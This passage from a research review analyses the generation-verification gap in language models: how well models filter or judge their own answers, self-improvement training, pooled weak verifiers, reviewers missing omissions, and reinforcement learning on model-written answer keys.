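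By the formula, filtering changes almost nothing if $b$ is close to $a$, so a lenient judge is of little use. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this leniency in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted 93% of its correct answers to mathematics problems but also a large number of wrong ones.

### Training compute is not size

Song and colleagues plot the gap against pretraining compute, which is roughly proportional to the parameter count multiplied by the number of training tokens. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, but Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text. The relative gap under scoring was 0.4% for Llama 2 7B and 6.2% for Llama 3 8B. Compute usually follows size more closely within a family, but Qwen2 0.5B is an exception. It has a third as many parameters as Qwen2 1.5B, but it took more than half as much compute because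 it was trained on more text.

The trend also weakened after instruction tuning. It disappeared in Qwen1.5-Chat on GSM8K and in Qwen2.5-Instruct on MATH, but remained in Llama 2-Chat, where it is based on three models. The result is therefore limited evidence about the word-list gap in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

An older experiment comes closer to isolating size because its models were all pretrained on the same amount of data, 850 billion tokens. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models, with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. Each model answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, code and other subjects, then gave a probability that its answer was true. The researchers compared accuracy on all answers with accuracy on those the model rated more than 50% likely to be true. The difference grew with model size,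 and they concluded that judging was improving faster than answering.

For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

In that experiment, however, Kadavath and colleagues took one answer per question and dropped the questions on which the model doubted itself. Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. If it can tell which ones it gets wrong, dropping them raises accuracy on the remaining questions from 50% to 100%. Choosing among many answers to the same question would gain nothing, because they would all be right or all be wrong. The 2022 result shows that larger models are better at declining questions they would get wrong, which is useful, but it does not show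 that they can pick out a better answer.

More recent evidence on size is limited. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-judging improved from 1.5B to 7B in Qwen, but that an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less reliable than its size would suggest. The paper makes no general claim about scale because it covers so few sizes per family.

### Facts and sudoku

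The gain from filtering almost disappears on factual questions. On Natural Questions, Qwen2's accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5B to 41.5% at 72B, but no model in any family gained even one point from filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. Davidson and colleagues instead attribute the result to the models' stage of learning.

A simpler worry is that the published figures for these questions cover only multiple-choice judging, the method that failed for some mid-sized models on mathematics. But a later paper, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), used written reasoning and found a similar pattern. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on tests of scientific, social and everyday knowledge.

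Results on mathematics are a poor guide to how well models check recalled facts. A model can check a sum by redoing it or looking for a mistake in the working, but a birth date has no working to check. The scaling result therefore gives little reason to expect larger models to be better at correcting a list of references or synonyms written from memory.

Models don't always gain from filtering their own answers, even when the answers are easy to check in principle. Anyone can verify a completed 4-by-4 sudoku by looking at its rows, columns and quadrants. On 288 such puzzles, filtering didn't help the three smaller Qwen2 models, but it raised the 72B model's share of correct solutions from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, while Llama 2 70B fell from 0.9% to zero. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked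 sudokus.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

When a model judges its own answers, increasing its size changes both the judge and the writer. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues paired every model in the Llama 2 and Qwen2 families with the others in its family. Gains grew as the judge became more capable with the writer held fixed, and shrank as the writer became more capable with the judge held fixed. A larger model is thus a better judge, but its own answers are harder to judge, which may be why its absolute gain from judging itself shows no clear trend with size.

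Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the second effect in *Variation in Verification*, using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2B to 72B parameters. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

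Filtering answers can narrow the gap between the models producing them. When GPT-4o judged answers to fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering cut Gemma 2 9B's deficit against the 27B model from 10.3 points to 2.5. The gain was greatest for weak to middling models, which made many errors that GPT-4o could catch.

A better judge also helps more in some cases than in others. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. One reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject correct solutions that differ from their own wrong ones. When a strong model wrote the answers, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference, and neither raised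 accuracy by more than about ten points.

### Training on the answers a model keeps

Developers can make the gain permanent by training a model on the answers it kept. Song and colleagues did this repeatedly with Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 72B. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but a large batch was less likely to contain a right answer. This decline did not occur when the researchers used the true answers to choose which ones to keep, so it probably happened because the models had kept some wrong answers and learned to repeat them.

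A simple equation describes the decline. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, assume that the larger the gap, the faster a model improves. If ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, the gap $G$ shrinks according to

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -r\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-rt}$$

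where $G_0$ is the starting gap, $G_\infty$ the level at which it settles, and $r$ a rate that they estimate from the data. The same fraction of the remaining gap disappears in each round, so early rounds bring most of the benefit. The curve fitted the measurements for Phi-4-mini closely. Without seeing any correct answers, that model went from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH training problems.

The fit is weaker evidence about judging than it looks. Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty, meaning how improbable the model finds an answer, rather than whether the answer is right. Their procedure first discards answers with low scores and then selects the one the model finds most probable for its length, so selected answers will nearly always look less uncertain than ordinary ones, even if the scores are worthless. Their models had only 1B to 8B parameters, so the equation has not been tested across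 a wide range of sizes. They also compared three training stages of one 1B design, all with the same number of parameters, and the gap was largest in the least trained version and smallest in the fully trained one.

The effect of size is clearer in logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models judge each of their own solutions several times. They then trained each model to prefer solutions it usually accepted over those it usually rejected. The 1B model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4B model went from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training the 4B model with the true answers raised it to 46.6%, so training on its own judgements gave about 60% of that gain. With a more elaborate procedure in which the model also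 revised its solutions, the 12B model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% with true answers.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy for its judgements to be useful. That threshold is based on very few models, and some of the difference follows from the arithmetic above, since a model that is right 8% of the time produces few correct answers for its filter to keep.

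The same approach may work outside mathematics. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models compared pairs of their own answers and trained on the results, in fields such as fiction where no answer is objectively correct. The trained model beat its original version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6B and 75.2% at 14B, where 50% would mean no change. This is the most direct evidence so far that the benefit grows with size in newer models. However, it measures the effect of a whole training method, and a larger model may simply learn more from equally good judgements.

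Training a model to judge answers can also improve its ability to produce them. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own mathematics answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Judging and producing answers evidently require much of the same skill, so a gap between them at a given model size need not be permanent.

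### Combining many weak judges

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that selects answers by combining the judgements of up to 33 other models instead of relying on the model's own. It defines the gap in almost the opposite way, as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, minus the share for which the system selects a correct one. A large gap in this sense means that the system often fails to select a correct answer when the samples contain one.

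Weaver gives more weight to better judges, and works out which they are mostly from how often they agree. If a share $\pi$ of answers is correct, and two judges make independent mistakes, the chance that both accept an answer is

$$\pi a_1 a_2 + (1-\pi) b_1 b_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of correct answers they accept, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the shares of wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and each judge accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Both will accept 45% of answers, compared with 36% if their verdicts were unrelated. Comparing many pairs of judges lets Weaver estimate every judge's rates, with correct labels for only 1% of the questions to estimate $\pi$. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because language models often make the same mistakes on hard questions.

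The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with 100 answers per question. Majority voting picks the most common answer and uses no judge.

| Writer | Judges | Majority voting | Weaver | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 8B | 57.2% | 70.0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Up to 72B | 71.6% | 87.6% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The larger set-up gained more in both absolute and relative terms, which fits the view that judging becomes more useful with scale. But its writer and its judges were both larger, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. It also isn't evidence about self-judging. When the 70B model judged its own answers, it averaged 68.2% on the four tests, no better than the 68.4% it got by taking the first answer.

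A small model can also judge answers well. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's judgements, and it kept about 98% of the full system's accuracy on answers from the 70B model. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's data and tested it on the rest, so it may not do as well on other material.

### Models that already check their work

The strongest challenge to the scaling trend comes from models trained to reason at length before answering. Lu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a model would gain by answering repeatedly until it accepted one of its own answers. They estimated some gain for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, but almost none for the newer Qwen3 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, even though these solved more problems.

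Lu and colleagues think these models have little left to gain from judging their answers because they already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. Such phrases are only a rough sign of checking, but a comparison of Qwen models before and after this kind of training also supports the explanation. The training made the models better at solving problems and reduced what they gained from judging their own answers.

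This is compatible with the trend in *Mind the Gap*, which came from base models without such training. Larger models in the newer experiment judged answers more accurately overall and rejected fewer correct ones, but many also accepted more wrong answers, particularly their own and those of models in the same family.

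## The case that judging cannot be relied on for a model's own answers

In most of the tests where judging did better than producing answers, the candidates came from outside the model, such as from a word list, a dictionary or a researcher who had altered a basketball score. A model that checks its own work has a harder task, because its wrong answers are ones it has already treated as plausible. Several groups of researchers report that judging loses much or all of its advantage when models check their own answers. Their evidence is stronger for single answers than for lists.

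### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising and everyday reasoning. Each model wrote its own responses, which crowd workers marked as correct or not, and also picked the correct response from a set of candidates. People did both tasks too. On ten of the datasets, including seven where both models did so, at least one model beat people at writing responses but did worse at choosing them.

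The models' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of wrong candidates they were given. On a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the others were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when the others were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both versions.

In a second test, the models answered questions about text they had just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design. People answered such questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing at least as well, but did not test this.

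According to the paradox hypothesis, a model judges worse than a person who writes equally well. This can be true even if the model judges better than it writes, so Davidson and colleagues are only partly right to describe the paradox as the reverse of the usual gap. In the image experiments, for example, the systems that chose between pictures were more accurate than the system that drew them, but West and colleagues still count the result as support for the hypothesis because people chose better than the systems did.

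The scores for writing and choosing answers are also hard to compare directly, because the writing task accepts any suitable response while the choosing task has only one right option. West and colleagues expect the paradox to be stronger in smaller models because GPT-3.5 often showed it more clearly than GPT-4, but they did not compare sizes within a model family.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

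*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models choose among their own answers. Each model sampled several answers to a question, then chose the one it judged best. The producing score was the accuracy of a randomly picked sample, and the judging score was the accuracy of the model's choice. The researchers tested 14 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). They reported no statistically significant gain from choosing in 54 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

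The Llama 2 results show how the gain varied with size. Each cell gives accuracy for a random pick, then for the model's choice, with the change in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 9.2% → 8.6% (−0.6) | 37.1% → 20.2% (−16.9) |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 16.8% → 16.8% (0.0) | 45.2% → 46.6% (+1.4) |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 44.0% → 46.2% (+2.2) | 53.2% → 56.4% (+3.2) |
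| Llama 2 7B, chat | 20.4% → 17.6% (−2.8) | 16.1% → 16.0% (−0.1) |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 28.3% → 22.8% (−5.5) | 25.5% → 25.5% (0.0) |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 42.5% → 36.6% (−5.9) | 47.8% → 46.2% (−1.6) |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be better at choosing. The base models fit this pattern, but larger chat versions did worse at choosing on GSM8K than smaller ones. In the newer Llama 3 base models, the change on GSM8K was −3.6 points at 8B and +1.1 at 70B, so the larger model again did better, but its result was only just above zero.

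This is a harsher test than comparing a yes/no score with a producing score. A model that chose at random would score the same as it did when producing answers, so a change of zero means either that its choices were uninformative or that its candidates were nearly all alike. A large drop needs another explanation. One possibility is that the researchers gave unusable replies, such as those that named no candidate, the score of the worst candidate. They report that such replies usually made up less than 5% of the total, which is too few to explain a drop of 16.9 points but could hide a gain of one or two.

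Better prompts did not help the Llama 2 chat models. Jiang and colleagues gave them two or three times as many worked examples, and examples with written reasons, but the changes were small or negative. When they made the wrong answers easier to spot, by replacing a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the models became much better at judging answers than at producing them. A model can evidently tell that "1969" does not answer a question about a capital city, but its own mistakes are rarely that obvious.

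Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which were pretrained partly by filling in missing stretches of text, also did better, gaining 4 to 6 points from choosing on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Jiang and colleagues suspect that learning only to predict the next token favours producing answers over judging them. This explanation is tentative because the Flan models also differ in training data.

### Newer evidence on a model's own mistakes

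Later experiments mostly confirm that models are poor judges of their own mistakes, and they help explain why. Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were by converting them into vectors and comparing how closely the vectors aligned. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose work resembled their own, and using them to filter those models' answers helped less. Models from another family were generally the most useful judges.

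*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models accept their own errors simply because those errors would fool any judge, and ruled this out for questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, which included some from each of them, without knowing which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's mistakes were, the analysis found that every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a model had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from another model, those ratios would raise the chance to about 70% and 90% for one of its own.

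The judges had no information about who wrote each answer, so favouritism cannot explain the result. More likely, whatever caused a model to answer wrongly also causes it to misjudge that answer.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did the opposite, keeping the mistake fixed and changing who seemed to have made it. The same error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For instance, many models corrected "1 + 1 = 3" from a user but let it stand in their own reply. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

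$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower on its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models, and Tsui describes it as consistent across families and sizes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so these models could recognise their mistakes but did not start checking for them unprompted.

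Asking for a verdict in a fresh prompt, which should avoid that problem, helped little with mistakes the models had actually made. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest under any conditions.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) partly rebuts this case. It uses two measures from signal detection theory: $d'$, which is zero when a judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and $c$, which is negative when the judge tends to say yes. On its own answers, the model had a $d'$ of 1.78 and a $c$ of −1.14. By the standard formulas, a judge with those values accepts about 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so it performs well above chance but still misses most mistakes.

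The model's lean towards yes varied with the wrong answer it was shown. Given wrong answers that it had not written, the model changed its answer in 75% of cases when the wrong answer was plausible, 93% when it was easier to reject and 99% when it was unrelated to the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* concludes that the model says yes more often when an answer is hard to judge. This is consistent with the evidence against self-judging, because a model's own mistakes are mostly hard to judge.

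The reliability of self-judging also depends on the type of question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares self-judging with a simpler signal, the average probability a model assigned to the words in its answer. Self-judging beat this signal for several models on some tasks but was unstable on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, self-judging did clearly worse on TruthfulQA than the probabilities. A model that can detect weak reasoning may still miss a false claim that is fluently written.

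Training can make small models better at judging their own answers without adding parameters, so poor self-judging is not an inevitable result of small size, at least in mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising on them, and the skill carried over to other models' solutions.

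### Pooling ten lists and filtering them

The experiments above concern questions with one answer. Chen and colleagues tried to use judging to repair lists. Each Qwen2.5 model sampled ten lists for the same question, and a program pooled all the words. The model then judged every word in the pool, and the words it accepted became the final list. If models judge better than they list, this should combine the variety of ten lists with the accuracy of the judge. They predicted that it would largely close the gap.

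| Model | F1 of one list | Pool precision | Pool coverage | Filtered precision | Filtered coverage | Filtered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.169 | 0.072 | 0.425 | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.126 |
| 7B | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.548 | 0.161 | 0.491 | 0.210 |
| 14B | 0.192 | 0.057 | 0.521 | 0.167 | 0.393 | 0.207 |
| 72B | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.490 | 0.094 | 0.442 | 0.143 |

The prediction failed. Filtering made the final list worse than a single list at three model sizes. At 14B it made the list slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Larger models did not benefit more from filtering.

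These results almost certainly come from the synonym test, although Chen and colleagues label them as word-list results. The scores for a single list are close to the synonym scores and far below the word-list scores, which reached 0.483 at 72B. A pool precision of 0.045 would also be very strange on word lists, where copying out all 15 words gives about 0.33. The paper's log of negative results includes the failure but not the name of the test. In a separate experiment that did use the word lists, pooling 16 samples gave much better coverage, reaching 0.71 at 7B, 0.80 at 14B and 0.84 at 72B.

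The set-up must also have differed in some way from the main synonym test, because a single list from the 72B model covered 0.42 of the synonyms here and 0.581 in the main test. Even ten pooled lists here covered less than one list did in the main test.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a ceiling. Filtering can remove words but not add them, so the final coverage cannot exceed the pool's coverage $R$. If the filtered list has precision $\pi$, then

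$$F_1 \le \frac{2R\pi}{R+\pi}$$

For the 72B model, $R$ is 0.490 and $\pi$ is 0.094, which gives a ceiling of 0.16. The measured score was 0.143.

They identify two causes. Ten lists together contained at most 55% of the synonyms in WordNet, so many right answers never reached the judge. The judge also accepted many wrong words, because a model's own suggestions tend to be nearly right. The wrong words did more damage than the missing synonyms. A filter that removed every wrong word would have raised the 72B model's ceiling to 0.66, even with half of the synonyms missing.

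But the table does not support Chen and colleagues' further claim that the models judged their own suggestions barely better than chance. Filtering roughly doubled precision at 72B and nearly tripled it at 14B. The averages imply that the 72B model accepted about 90% of the right words and 41% of the wrong ones. A judge with those rates would have an F1 of 0.78 on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong words, close to the 0.786 that the 72B model scored on the ordinary synonym questions. By the same rough calculation, the three smaller models would score higher than they did on the ordinary questions.

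The judge seems to have been about as good as before, but the task was much harder. Half of the candidates in the ordinary test are right, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the 72B model's pool. Even if a judge accepted 90% of the right words and only 10% of the wrong ones, just 30% of the words on its final list would be right. WordNet also omits some synonyms, which makes the result look even worse.

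The experiment therefore shows that ordinary judging ability is not enough to filter the wrong answers out of a long list of guesses. It is weaker evidence that models are especially bad at judging their own answers.

### Why reviewers miss omissions

In practice, a model's list often goes to a reviewer, which may be another model or the same one. Given the list "ladder, pillow, kitten, candle" from the double-letter example, the reviewer only has to strike out the wrong word, "candle", but it has to come up with the missing words, "ribbon" and "copper", itself, which is the task the first model failed at.

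Chen and colleagues make this precise by imagining a reviewer with perfect judgement, who can find every wrong entry on a list by checking each word once. But suppose two questions have the same list, and one has another right answer that the reviewer never thinks of. Every check gives the same result for both questions, so the reviewer cannot tell which list is complete. Knowing how many right answers there should be would show that a list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

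One experiment tested real reviewers on 240 synonym lists. Each reviewer saw a correct list, a version with two wrong words added, and a version with two correct words removed. Reviewers could propose words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Added wrong words found | Missing right words found | Wrongly removed per correct list | Wrongly added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.706 | 0.100 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
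| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.860 | 0.148 | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.860 | 0.375 | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 7B model found wrong entries seven times as often as omissions, and the 72B model a little over twice as often. Much of the larger model's improvement on omissions came from proposing far more words. It added more than five words to lists that were already complete according to WordNet, although some of them may have been real synonyms.

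The detection rates for wrong entries also need correcting for the right words each model struck out. A correct list had between three and eight words. If a typical one had four, the 7B model struck out about half of the right words, which makes its detection rate of 0.706 less impressive. On the same assumption, the 72B model struck out only about a quarter of the right words and caught more of the wrong ones. Larger reviewers were therefore better at spotting wrong entries, by more than the detection rates alone suggest.

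For a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.1, Chen and colleagues made the correction explicitly by subtracting the rate at which the model proposed the same kind of edit to a correct list. This time they also used word lists, where the reviewer could see all 15 candidates.

| Test | Error | Found | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Wrong entry | 0.943 | 0.640 | 0.303 |
| Word lists | Omission | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.092 |
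| Synonyms | Wrong entry | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.204 |
| Synonyms | Omission | 0.569 | 0.842 | −0.273 |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 was reliably good at finding wrong entries on both tests. Its score of 0.092 for finding omissions on word lists was not statistically distinguishable from zero, even though the reviewer could have found every missing word by reading through the candidates.

The negative figure for synonyms is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 got credit for finding an omission only if it named a missing word, but any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. Naming a particular missing synonym by luck is much less likely than adding any word at all, so subtracting false alarms takes away too much. The figure shows that GPT-5.1 added words to most lists whether or not they needed any, but not that its additions were worse than random guesses.

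If reviewers mainly delete entries, repeated review will make lists more precise but not more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a set of 43,227 school test questions written by ten models. After the models had reviewed their own answer keys, 316 of the faulty keys for fill-in questions had omissions and 33 had wrong entries. This ratio is at best a rough indication, because an automated grader classified the errors, and when it saw the same fill-in questions again it repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts.

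Outside information can fix errors that a model cannot fix by reviewing its own work. Most of the test suites from Qwen2.5-14B rejected correct programs. Chen and colleagues repaired the suites by running a known correct program for each problem and replacing every wrong expected value with the program's actual output. The share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The method requires a correct program, which on a real task may be what someone is trying to write.

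### Training on a model-written answer key

Errors in an answer key matter more when another model learns from it. Chen and colleagues measured the harm by training two copies of the same model in the same way with reinforcement learning, one with a key written by Qwen2.5-14B and the other with a reference key. Each copy gave one answer to each question and earned a reward if the answer was in its key.

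In the cleaner of the two experiments, the task was to give a whole number that fits a rule, such as "between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5". A program could compute the complete reference key. The 14B model's key was nearly as good, with a coverage of 0.926 and a precision of 0.987. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on new rules rose from 88.8% to 95.3% with the model-written key and to 97.2% with the exact one. The 1.9-point gap between the keys varied from 0.1 to 3.2 points over six repetitions, always in favour of the exact key.

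On synonyms, the 14B model's answer key included only 50.7% of WordNet's answers, and for about nine in ten questions it left out at least one. The cost was also much larger.

| Model trained | Before training | Model-written key | WordNet key | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 69.5% | 92.9% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% | 61.2% | 93.2% | 32.0 |
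| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.0% | 70.1% | 96.6% | 26.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.1% | 63.7% | 91.9% | 28.2 |

The penalty rises with the size of the trained model up to 14B and then falls. The benefit of training on the model-written key shrinks steadily as the trained model gets larger. It was 15.9 points at 3B, 13.3 at 7B and 4.6 at 14B, and the 72B model ended up 3.9 points worse than before training. Training on a 14B model's key may add little if the trained model has already learned more synonyms than the key contains. Apart from the 3B model, each figure comes from only three repetitions.

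These differences of 18.5 to 32.0 points probably overstate the loss in real ability. WordNet supplied both the reference key and the final scores, so one copy was trained on the same standard used to grade it. The other copy lost marks for any real synonym that WordNet omits. Without people to check the disputed answers, we can't tell how much of the difference reflects worse knowledge of synonyms.

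Omissions were probably not the main cause of the damage either. The task asked for only one synonym, and the 3B model mostly gave common words that the key included. After training on the model-written key, about 12% of its correct answers would have gone unrewarded because the key lacked them. Wrong entries affected more answers, as 17.9% of those the key accepted were wrong by WordNet's standard, compared with 4.1% for the copy trained on WordNet. Omissions might do more harm on a task that rewards complete lists.

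The same 14B model wrote the key for every run, and only the trained model varied in size, so the experiment does not test whether larger models write keys that are safer to train on. In the main synonym test, the 72B model had better coverage than the 14B model but slightly lower precision. Based on that result, a key written by the 72B model would probably leave out fewer synonyms but might contain just as many wrong ones.

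## Whether listing and judging are compared fairly

Chen and colleagues compared one list, written in a single reply, with 15 separate yes/no answers. The two tasks differ in answer format, number of replies and the score a model can get by guessing, and any of these could create a gap. The paper's controls and some arithmetic on its published scores suggest that such differences account for a large part of the word-list gap, and for almost all of it at 72B.

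### Tick-boxes instead of a list

A model writing a list has to copy words from the prompt and decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues removed the need to decide when to stop, and most of the need to copy, by asking the model to fill in a form with every word in the order given, each marked true or false. They also tried the ordinary format with the words shuffled, in case the order mattered.

| Model | Ordinary list, F1 | Shuffled words, F1 | Tick-box form, F1 | Judging one word at a time, F1 | Listed words that were not in the prompt |
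|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.207 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.599 | 42% |
| 7B | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.364 | 0.657 | 5% |
| 14B | 0.396 | 0.373 | 0.528 | 0.761 | 1% |

The ordinary lists scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower than in the main experiment, which set a different limit on the length of replies. Shuffling made little difference. The form raised scores at every model size but left them 0.23 to 0.30 below the scores for judging.

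The last column shows that more than two-fifths of the words the 3B model listed were not among the 15 it had to choose from, a problem specific to this smallest model. A program could delete the invented words automatically. If the model's lists were about as long as the true sets, this would raise its F1 from 0.21 to about 0.26, so most of its gap has some other cause.

The form removed 24% of the difference between listing and judging at 3B, 7% at 7B and 36% at 14B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the format explains part of the gap in small models but very little in large ones, but their scores don't support the claim about large models, since the form helped the 14B model most. The 7B figure is probably too low, because 12% of that model's forms were unreadable. If the unreadable forms scored zero, the readable ones averaged 0.41, which would put the share removed at 23%.

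### One reply or fifteen

An appendix to the same paper tests the effect of format separately from that of the number of replies, and it includes the 72B model. Each model handled the 15 words in three ways. It listed the words that satisfied the rule, wrote yes or no for every word in one reply, and answered a separate question about each word. All three methods produce a set of accepted words, so they can be scored with the same F1.

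| Model | Listing | Yes or no for every word, one reply | Separate questions | Emission | Batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.231 | 0.004 |

The gap between listing and judging is the sum of two parts. *Emission* is how much worse a model does when it writes only the words that qualify than when it gives a verdict on every word in one reply. *Batching* is how much worse it does when it gives all its verdicts in one reply than when it gives them one at a time.

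That total is almost the same at all three sizes (0.24, 0.26 and 0.24), but its cause changes. At 7B, nearly three-quarters of the gap comes from batching, since the model makes more mistakes when it handles 15 words together, whatever the format. At 72B, batching adds nothing to the gap, because the model can judge all the words in a single reply. The gap appears only when the reply leaves out the words the model would reject.

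The 72B model matches its judging score on the word lists when it is told to write a verdict next to every word, without 15 separate questions or any extra knowledge. This is the most important qualification to the claim that the gap persists with size. The instruction probably helps because the model can no longer skip a word, as it can when it writes an ordinary list.

Chen and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They regard emission as the lasting difficulty, because it grows with model size while batching disappears. But in the test with the form, they attribute the remaining difference to the difficulty of constructing a set. A model that ticks boxes doesn't construct a set, and its task is nearly identical to writing yes or no for every word. So by the appendix's definitions, the form removes emission, and the remaining difference is batching. Chen and colleagues did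 not try the form at 72B, but the appendix suggests that it would have closed most of the gap there.

The appendix leaves the 3B model out of the split, so each trend rests on only three points. The scores for separate questions are lower than the judging scores in the main results, by 0.01 at 7B, 0.03 at 14B and 0.05 at 72B, and the paper does not explain the difference. In the appendix, the 72B model judged slightly worse than the 14B model.

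The comparison might also seem unfair because judging gets 15 replies and listing gets only one. Chen and colleagues argue that extra attempts don't close the gap, since even 16 pooled lists from the 72B model covered only 84% of the right answers, compared with about 98% for separate questions. Coverage alone can't settle that, because a list of all 15 words would have perfect coverage, and the paper doesn't report the pools' precision. A fairer test might keep only the words that appear in most of the 16 lists.

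### Writing the rule as a program

In another control, the models wrote a short Python function instead of listing or judging words. The function returns true for any word that satisfies the rule, and a computer ran it on the 15 words. For the rule "contains th", one line of code is enough.

| Model | Listing F1 | Judging F1 | F1 of the program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
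| 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |

Every function ran without an error. Even the 3B model understood all four rules well enough to state them precisely, so its poor lists do not come from misunderstanding the task. Parameter count made almost no difference to how well models stated the rules, though it affected both listing and judging.

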